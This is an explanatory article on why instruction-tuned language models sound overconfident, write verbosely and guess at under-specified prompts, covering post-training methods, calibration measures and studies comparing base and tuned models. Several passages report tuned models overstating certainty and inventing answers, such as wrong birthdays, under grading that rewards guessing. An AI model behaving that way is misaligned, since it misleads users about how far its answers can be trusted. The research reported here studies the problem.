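# Overconfidence and verbosity in instruction-tuned models: why they give polished answers to under-specified prompts

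## What are overconfidence, verbosity and under-specification, and how is a chat model made?

Instruction-tuned models are the language models behind chat products such as ChatGPT. Companies train them first on large amounts of text, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. These models often sound more confident than their accuracy warrants, write more than the question needs, and answer even when the request leaves out something important.

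OpenAI acknowledged much of this when it released ChatGPT as a free research preview, which MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI’s latest fix for GPT-3* (2022) reported on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or made no sense. It also said the model was "often excessively verbose", partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Ideally, the model would have asked a clarifying question when a query was ambiguous, but OpenAI said it usually guessed what the user meant.

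ChatGPT could ask for clarification, but it mostly did not. In a sample chat in the same post, a user pastes a fragment of code and asks how to fix it, and ChatGPT asks what the code should do and whether there is more of it. Newer models can often recognize an ambiguous query when someone asks them to judge it, but they still rarely ask about it unprompted, according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026).

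### Verbosity and under-specification

Verbosity is length beyond what a correct and sufficient answer needs. Someone who types "What is the capital of Australia?" needs one word. A reply that adds the city's founding, its population and its rivalry with Sydney is verbose, even if every sentence is true.

A long answer is not always a verbose one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2026) compares two replies to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence of advice, and the other is a formatted plan with headings and lists. A person who sleeps badly may well want the plan. Measuring verbosity therefore requires judging what the question called for, not just counting words. The working that reasoning models write out before they answer is a separate matter, because Lambert notes that extra length there goes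 together with better results.

A request is under-specified when it omits something the right answer depends on. "How long should I boil an egg?" is under-specified because soft and hard yolks need different times. Some under-specified requests are ambiguous, meaning they have several distinct readings. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did The Office end?", which could refer to the American or the British series. Other requests have only one reading but lack a necessary fact. If a user asks for a dinner menu for six without mentioning a guest's nut allergy, the request is clear, but the model could suggest a dish that the guest can't safely eat.

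The possible readings of a prompt are rarely equally likely. Most people who ask whose face is on the ten-dollar bill mean the American one, though Canada and Australia have ten-dollar notes too. A missing detail also doesn't always change the answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" doesn't say whether to measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but Nahum and colleagues point out that both criteria may pick the same building. The difference then matters only if a follow-up question depends on it.

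### From base model to chat model

A chat model starts as a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A base model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because it extends the pattern. All later training is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model on them with the same next-token loss as before, normally counting only the answer's tokens. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each next token of the example, so the model learns to imitate the examples. For ChatGPT, trainers wrote both sides of whole conversations. OpenAI saw a problem with this because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the example reflects what the trainer knows. For example, a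 trainer who remembers the date of a battle states it without hedging, and the model learns to state such dates the same way whether or not it knows them.

Preference training works from comparisons. Raters rank two or more answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*, and the standard version turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

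$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chat model toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the chat model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

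Both methods reward answers that appeal to raters. Accuracy counts to the extent that raters notice it, but length or a confident tone can count too. OpenAI acknowledged that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Each training episode also usually consists of one prompt and one answer, which gets a single score before any user has replied.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the rater with software that checks the model's answers to mathematics problems or programming tasks. In the simple version that Lambert and his colleagues used for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, the model gets a reward for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, regardless of how confident the answer sounds.

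The mix of these stages has changed a great deal. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT followed, was trained on about 10,000 SFT examples and then with RLHF. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, but only about 10,000 checkable prompts. Training for DeepSeek R1, a 2025 Chinese reasoning model, put large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems near the start, returned to SFT with about 800,000 examples, and finished with a blend of checkable and preference rewards. By Lambert's account, several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and distill them into one; Kimi K3 combines nine. The companies behind the leading products do not publish their full recipes. A 2023 result about "RLHF models" may therefore describe a form of training that current models no longer receive.

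### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy on the same questions. Calibration describes a set of answers, not a single answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain that it also differs from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which answers are wrong. The researchers checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them, although post-training tends to make calibration worse.

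The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into *M* bins by confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and they average these differences, giving each bin a weight according to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

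Here *N* is the number of answers and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number in bin *m*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The first bin is off by 0.20 and the second by 0, so the ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. The ECE measures the size of the gap but not its direction. An underconfident model that was right 90% of the time at 70% confidence would also be off by 0.20, so a high ECE is evidence of overconfidence only if confidence is higher than accuracy.

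ECE also changes with the number and boundaries of the bins. A worse problem, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), is that a model can get a perfect ECE of zero by always reporting its overall success rate as its confidence. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this "bucket collapse", since all the answers fall into one bin and the confidence is of little use.

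For this reason researchers often report the Brier score as well, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y* (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better. The table compares three imaginary models that each answer 200 questions and get 130 right. The overconfident one is the model from the example above.

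| Model | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% on 100 answers (70 right), 60% on 100 (60 right) | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| Uninformative | 65% on all 200 answers (130 right) | 0 | 0.228 |
| Informative | 95% on 100 answers (95 right), 35% on 100 (35 right) | 0 | 0.138 |

The last two models have the same ECE, but only the informative model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check and which to trust. The Brier score separates them because it adds the calibration error to a measure of how poorly the confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. For the overconfident model, these two parts are 0.020 and 0.225.

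Like ECE, the Brier score can mislead when read without the accuracy. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, LLaMA-3's ECE was worse in Chinese (0.42) than in any other language, but its Brier score in Chinese was almost the best outside English. The model got most of the Chinese questions wrong at fairly low confidence, and squaring a gap of 0.42 shrinks it to about 0.18.

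### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The formula needs a confidence figure, which researchers can get in three ways. Probability confidence comes from the model's outputs. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability that the model assigns to the letter it picks. Sampling confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning. If a researcher asks the same question ten times and eight of the answers agree, the confidence is 80%. Answers are grouped by meaning because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, does this by testing whether each answer implies the other. A model can repeat the same mistake ten times, so agreement does not prove correctness, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cautions. Stated confidence is the certainty the model expresses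 in words or numbers when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". An ordinary user sees only the text, so stated confidence comes closest to what people rely on.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared probability and stated confidence on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. Llama-3.2-3B got 23% right, and its ECE was 0.085 by probability and 0.625 by stated confidence. For all five main models, stated confidence was at least 60 percentage points above accuracy. On four easier benchmarks, the difference between the two measures mostly disappeared or reversed. These were small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the gap may differ in size for large commercial models.

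Probability confidence also depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence unchanged and varied only the preceding text when they measured the answer's probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and a probability. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the same answers went from mostly underconfident to overconfident in every case. In eight of the combinations, the change also reversed which had the lower ECE, stated or probability confidence. Such differences in set-up may partly explain why earlier comparisons of the two reached opposite conclusions. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of confidence the researchers measured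 and how.

### Not knowing the answer, and not knowing the question

A low confidence figure does not show where the uncertainty comes from. It can come from missing knowledge, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, as when the question is clear but the fact is obscure or too recent. More training, a search tool or a better model can reduce it. Researchers class uncertainty about what the user meant as a form of aleatoric uncertainty. Nahum and colleagues give the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A complete archive of sports results would not settle this question, because only the user knows which championship they meant.

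Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classifies under-specified prompts as a source of it. Uncertainty from an under-specified prompt is irreducible if the system has to answer from the prompt alone, but in a conversation, asking the user one question may be enough to remove it.

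The usual measures don't separate the two sources of uncertainty. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" as its main example. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned both might name each in half of its samples, which gives a sampling confidence of 50%. A model whose samples are split evenly between two names on a clear question would also get 50%, but asking the user what they meant wouldn't help.

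Missing knowledge can also hide an ambiguity. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film may answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, with a sampling confidence of 100%, even when the user meant the cartoon. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the valid answers to a question from those a given model can produce. To estimate the latter, they have the model propose an answer, rewrite the question so that only that answer fits, and then answer the rewritten question from scratch. An answer counts if the model reliably gives it again. On AmbigQA, a question set in which many questions have more than one valid answer, larger and more capable models generally covered more of the valid answers, but even the best fell well short of covering them all.

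Comparing answers can also make a clear question look ambiguous, because a model with shaky knowledge may give different answers to two rewordings of the same reading. Nahum and colleagues therefore ignore the answers and instead have a model list the possible readings of a question, then measure how varied the list is. This needed less computation than comparing answers and was somewhat more accurate. But across three benchmarks it scored only 63 at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, against 61 for comparing answers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

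## Does post-training make models overstate their certainty?

Researchers have compared dozens of open models before and after post-training by asking both versions the same questions. The tuned version is usually more confident than the base version, and often more confident than its accuracy justifies. But the size of the effect depends on how researchers measure confidence, and they disagree about which stage of training causes most of it.

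### Early results from Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions with lettered options and used the probability a model assigned to each letter as its confidence. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on many tests, including LogiQA, a set of logic questions that are hard for language models. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse.

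Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF from the same base models. These models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, which did not surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. A temperature *T* changes each probability *p<sub>i</sub>* as follows:

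$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives 97% to option A and 1% each to B, C and D. At a temperature of 2.5, A drops to about 68% and the other three rise to about 11% each. A is still the most likely answer, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had inflated the probabilities fairly uniformly. The tuned models' probabilities were still useful for judging which answers were likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

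Calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published the following year, showed a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration worse. Neither company released the base models it had tested, so outside researchers could not repeat the comparisons. Later studies mostly use open models, whose developers often publish both the base and post-trained versions.

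### Fifty answers to each question

The largest of these studies comes from Apple. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They measured sampling confidence from 50 answers to each question and counted the most common answer as the model's choice.

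Two of the four question sets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), contained mathematics problems. The other two, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, contained factual questions. The models answered in two styles, either a word or short phrase or a full sentence. On the mathematics problems, they also used a third style, chain of thought, in which they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

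Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were not, and these were typically overconfident. They would repeatedly give the same answer to a question, even when that answer was wrong. This matched the researchers' prediction that next-token training favors calibration, while training on rewards or preferences does not necessarily do so.

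The difference could be very large. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a smoothed expected calibration error of 0.03 or less in both direct styles, while the tuned version's errors were 0.50 and 0.95. An error of 0.95 means the model gave the same answer to a question almost every time, and that answer was almost always wrong.

The set-up may have contributed to that extreme figure. Nakkiran and colleagues noticed that some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when told to reply with a single word. The researchers discarded these longer responses to the mathematics problems, so the remaining answers may not be typical of the model.

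Larger and more accurate models were not clearly better calibrated. Among overconfident models, higher accuracy did limit the calibration error, since a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average. Apart from this limit, the researchers found little relationship between accuracy and calibration. Kadavath and colleagues saw calibration improve with size, but they used a different measure and tested base models choosing between lettered options.

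Even 50 samples may not capture all of a model's uncertainty if they all come from one wording of the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that models may answer differently when someone rephrases a question without changing its meaning. They compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases. The uncertainty measured from the paraphrases separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Cox and colleagues call this calibration, but it is a test of ranking and can't detect overconfidence, because a model could get a perfect score even if all its confidence figures were far too high.

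### Underconfidence after written reasoning

When models wrote out their reasoning, base models became underconfident on both sets of math problems, while tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

The underconfidence on GSM8K arises because sampling confidence is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If a model solves a problem 50 times, reaching the right answer in 30 attempts and various wrong answers in the other 20, its most common answer is right but its confidence is only 60%. If most questions follow this pattern, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is much lower. Nakkiran and colleagues found roughly this in the base models on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always correct but often had only a small lead.

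A user who asks once gets one of those 50 attempts. In the example, that answer has a 60% chance of being right, so 60% confidence is accurate for this user. The model is underconfident only if someone collects many answers and takes the most common one.

### Stated confidence after tuning

Measuring confidence by sampling requires many answers, and users rarely see probabilities. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, therefore measured both stated confidence and probability confidence. They compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy (grade-school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They took the most probable answer as the model's choice, then used a second prompt to ask the model for the probability that this answer was correct.

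On ARC-Easy, Llama answered 82.2% of the questions correctly both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. Stated confidence rose for all three models on all three tests. Accuracy sometimes rose too. Mistral's went from 57.4% to 69.2% on CommonsenseQA, so some increase in confidence was justified there.

The table gives the results of Proskurina and colleagues for each base model, followed by those for its tuned version.

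| Test and model | Accuracy (%) | Average stated confidence (%) | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, Qwen | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 0.353 → 0.228 | 0.069 → 0.113 |
| ARC-Easy, Mistral | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 0.108 → 0.119 | 0.084 → 0.102 |
| ARC-Easy, Llama | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 0.330 → 0.085 | 0.080 → 0.085 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 0.408 → 0.298 | 0.044 → 0.213 |
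| MMLU, Mistral | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 0.366 → 0.354 | 0.012 → 0.223 |
| MMLU, Llama | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.166 → 0.237 | 0.005 → 0.059 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 0.591 → 0.470 | 0.016 → 0.127 |
| CommonsenseQA, Mistral | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 0.249 → 0.276 | 0.051 → 0.152 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 0.240 → 0.159 | 0.077 → 0.115 |

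The expected calibration error (ECE) of probability confidence rose after tuning in all nine cases. The clearest example is Mistral on MMLU, where ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.223 while accuracy hardly changed. The new error is almost certainly overconfidence, although ECE alone doesn't show the direction of an error. Before tuning, the average probability must have been within about one percentage point of accuracy, and tuning then concentrated the probability on fewer options without improving accuracy.

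The error in stated confidence fell in six of the nine cases. The base models' average stated confidence had been below their accuracy in eight of the nine, so the rise in confidence could reduce the error.

Llama's results show why this improvement can be misleading. The base version's average stated confidence was between 47% and 49% on all three tests, and the tuned version's was between 90% and 92%. Neither average tracked the difficulty of the test, so tuning seems, at least on average, to have raised Llama's confidence from one nearly constant level to another. The error fell on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was closer to 91% than to 48%, and rose on MMLU, where accuracy was closer to 48%.

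Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar in their base models. When they asked a model whether one of its own answers was true, without giving it examples, the probability of "true" was typically close to 50%. The base version of Llama may have done much the same, so its low stated confidence is weak evidence that it recognized its own limits.

A model that gives a confidence of about 90% on every test will look most overconfident on the hardest questions. This may help explain the large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy that Karmakar and Chatterjee found on MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark.

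Qwen did not follow this pattern. Its stated confidence rose after tuning but stayed below its accuracy on all three tests. Its confidence was lowest, at 39.0%, on CommonsenseQA, the test on which it did best. On MMLU, the tuned version was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.298, even though its average stated confidence (68.7%) was close to its accuracy (71.7%). It was overconfident on some groups of answers and underconfident on others, and these errors nearly canceled out in the average.

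Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for every chosen answer. The explanations became more similar after tuning in all nine cases. On CommonsenseQA, this was still true when the model chose the same answer before and after tuning and the researchers cut the explanations to equal length. This matters for sampling confidence because five similar explanations provide less independent support for an answer than five different ones.

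### Why some studies find no harm

An earlier comparison found that post-training sometimes improved calibration. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, tested seven models and their tuned versions on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, everyday reasoning and other subjects. Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) fell after tuning for OLMo-7B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and for Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

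Oh and Hwang then used a stricter measure, static calibration error. ECE uses only the probability of the option the model chose, while static calibration error uses the probabilities of all the options. If a model gives 60% to A and 40% to B, ECE uses only the 60%. Static calibration error also measures whether options given 40% are right 40% of the time. Where ECE had fallen, static calibration error rose or barely changed.

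The researchers also tried three ways of measuring the model's confidence. The first adds up the model's scores for every token in an option's text. This works poorly when the options are nearly identical, such as four masses in kilograms that differ only in the exponent. The second uses only the lowest-scoring token in each option. With this method, static calibration error fell by about 1% to 6% for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two of the tests. The third uses the probability of the option's letter, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. When the researchers used this method with the stricter measure, post-training increased the error for every model on every test.

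That result is less decisive than it sounds, because Oh and Hwang chose to focus on the stricter measure only after seeing that it rose consistently with the first method. A better argument for using letters is that a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, which makes the probability of any one wording hard to interpret, as Kadavath and colleagues explained. Letters avoid this problem, so they are probably the fairest way to measure how well calibrated a base model was before tuning.

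Oh and Hwang also ranked the models by how much their error had changed, using letters and the stricter measure. The increase from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to its chat version was the second-largest on five of the six tests and the third-largest on the medical questions. OLMo-7B had the largest increase on every test, and Qwen2-72B had the smallest.

Because the order was so stable, Oh and Hwang think differences in training data and methods explain most of it. Model size may also matter, since the largest model changed least. The ranking uses relative changes, so it does not measure how overconfident the Llama 2 chat model was. A model that started with a very small error could rank high and still be fairly well calibrated after tuning.

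### Which stage of training does the damage?

Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished model that has gone through several stages of training. Two studies looked at the stages separately and reached different conclusions.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B further and measured its next-token probabilities in three tasks: continuing ordinary text, completing a name in a Wikipedia sentence, and choosing the right letter on MMLU. SFT generally made calibration worse, and additional passes through the training data usually increased the error. RLHF did not significantly worsen calibration further.

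The effect of SFT on calibration depended on the examples. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, harmed calibration the most. OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, harmed it less, even with the same number of examples. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, though its calibration worsened after that.

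Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are so alike. They also found that longer pretraining on a large, varied collection of text generally improved calibration, so longer training is not harmful in itself.

Nakkiran and colleagues studied a different family of models, comparing the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of Zephyr, an open chat model built on it. One version had gone through SFT only, and the other through SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated.

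Zhu and colleagues found that calibration was worse after SFT than with no tuning, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that it was better after SFT alone than after SFT followed by DPO. Both findings could be true if each stage adds some error. The studies' main disagreement is over whether preference training makes calibration worse after SFT.

The difference in what the studies measured is unlikely, on its own, to explain why Zhu and colleagues found no further harm. They used next-token probabilities, while Nakkiran and colleagues used repeated answers. But Kadavath and colleagues also used next-token probabilities, and their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated. The choice of task doesn't easily explain the result either, because one of the tasks Zhu and colleagues used was multiple-choice questions, where other researchers had found damage after RLHF.

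A more likely explanation is that RLHF may have done little harm in their study because they used LoRA, which limited how much the model could change. LoRA saves computing power by leaving the model's original weights unchanged and training a small number of additional ones. In their own SFT experiments, further passes through the data with LoRA often changed the calibration error by only about 0.001, while ordinary fine-tuning made it visibly worse. Zephyr's developers, by contrast, trained all of the model's weights during DPO.

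Other differences could have contributed. Zhu and colleagues began RLHF with a model that three passes through Alpaca had already made less well calibrated. They reused Alpaca's instructions for RLHF, with GPT-4 ranking the answers instead of people. They also used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, while Zephyr's developers used DPO. Each study followed only one 7-billion-parameter model through its stages, so neither can separate these factors. SFT on narrow data and preference training that changes all the weights both remain plausible causes.

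### Limits of the comparisons

Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters. The companies behind the leading products rarely publish their base models, so outsiders can't tell how much of those products' overconfidence comes from post-training. For most tuned open models, the published comparisons show only the combined effect of all the post-training steps.

The prompts may account for part of the difference between base and tuned models. Nakkiran and colleagues gave base models five solved examples as plain text, and gave tuned models the same examples in a chat format with added instructions about how to answer. Kim and Kang showed that the text before an answer can greatly change its probability even when the answer stays the same. Prompt differences are less likely to explain the results for Zephyr, because the SFT and DPO versions were both chat models.

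Nearly all the questions also had one accepted answer, which researchers need to calculate accuracy. Requests for advice, a summary or a travel plan usually have many acceptable answers. An under-specified question may have a different right answer for each user. If a user asks how long to boil an egg and the model confidently answers six minutes, researchers can't use an answer key to tell whether the model was overconfident.

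## Why does post-training push confidence up?

Next-token training tends to keep a model's probabilities in line with how often it is right. Preference training and reinforcement learning have other objectives, which don't necessarily do this. That explains why calibration can get worse after post-training, but not why confidence usually goes up. Researchers have proposed three reasons for the increase: tests and rewards that give no credit for "I don't know", raters and reward models that favor certainty, and the chat format itself. All three could be true at once. The evidence for them ranges from a mathematical proof to a single reported finding.

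### Why next-token training favors calibration

The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that followed. Nakkiran and colleagues use it to explain why base models are well calibrated. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a group of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on all these questions, without learning anything new.

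If each question has only two possible answers and the model gives the leading one a probability of *p*, the average loss on this group is:

$$L(p) = -0.6\,\ln p - 0.4\,\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is 0.696 at 70% confidence and falls to its minimum, 0.673, at 60%. Underconfidence also raises the loss, to 0.693 at 50%.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider corrections that depend only on the model's confidence in its leading answer, such as "whenever the confidence is 70%, lower the probability of every wording of that answer". They show that a model's sampling confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such correction would lower its loss on that set. They also prove that these corrections can only slightly lower the loss of a nearly calibrated model.

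The theorem applies to any language model, but it doesn't establish that a model learns the corrections during training. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues rely on the conjecture that a base model has made every improvement it could easily learn by the end of its training. Earlier theoretical work supports a similar but weaker claim.

Some corrections may be hard to learn because a language model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely by the right amount, the model has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". Before the answer begins, it therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up at Paris. The researchers prove that if such estimates are available throughout the answer, a small amount of extra computation is enough to apply the correction. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models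 can produce these estimates.

They ran one such experiment on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and answer style, they trained a small LoRA add-on to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. Models with more predictable answers were better calibrated. This fits the poor calibration of base models after written reasoning, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. But the result is a correlation within one family of models on one set of questions.

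The proof covers losses that are lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The next-token loss has this property, but the objectives of RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks do not. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect calibration after these kinds of training, although their theory doesn't rule it out.

Zhu and colleagues found that SFT generally made calibration worse, even though it uses the next-token loss and so, by this argument, should do little harm to calibration. Their finding is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the loss on the test questions, not on the training examples. A model's loss can keep falling on its training examples while it rises on other text.

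Nakkiran and colleagues describe this problem in image classifiers. Developers often keep training a classifier after its loss on new images starts to rise, because it continues to make fewer mistakes. Some of these classifiers become severely overconfident. Several passes through a narrow set of examples such as Alpaca may affect a language model in the same way. This is only a guess, but it would explain why additional passes usually increased the error in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

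### How a reward sharpens the probabilities

For RLHF, with its penalty for moving too far from the starting model, there is a standard formula for the best possible result. If π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before preference training and π is the ideal model afterwards, then:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

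Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. DPO relies on the same relationship.

The numbers in the following example are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, the reward for A is 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The factor for A is then *e*², or about 7.39, relative to a factor of 1 for B:

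$$\pi(A) = \frac{0.6 \times 7.39}{0.6 \times 7.39 + 0.4} \approx 0.92$$

If the model was originally calibrated, A is right on 60% of questions like this. Suppose A gets the extra point only for its more appealing tone. Accuracy then stays at 60% while confidence rises to 92%. The next-token loss on these questions would rise from 0.673 to about 1.05, so next-token training would push the probability back down. In preference training, only the penalty limits the increase. With a stronger penalty (β = 2), A would rise to 71%, and with a weaker one (β = 0.25) it would reach 99%.

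Sharper probabilities are overconfident when the reward increases confidence by more than it increases accuracy, which doesn't always happen. If the extra point always went to the right answer, A would rise to 92% on the questions where it is right, and B would rise from 40% to 83% on the others. The model's leading answer would then always be right, but its average confidence would be 88%, so the model would be underconfident.

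The formula also suggests why changing the temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues. If answers that were already more likely also tend to earn more reward, training exaggerates the existing differences in probability. In the simplest case, where the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of the starting probability, the formula raises every probability to the same power. A temperature of 2.5 exactly undoes a power of 2.5. Real rewards are unlikely to be this regular, and training doesn't reach the ideal result, but an approximate version of this pattern would produce the fairly uniform inflation they saw.

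### Scoring that rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such answers partly to the base model. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn someone's birthday only from a text that mentions it. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that the share of such facts a calibrated base model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should invent an answer for at least about 20% of birthdays.

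Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know." They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, because it always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and therefore a positive expected score.

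"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the software benchmark SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts.

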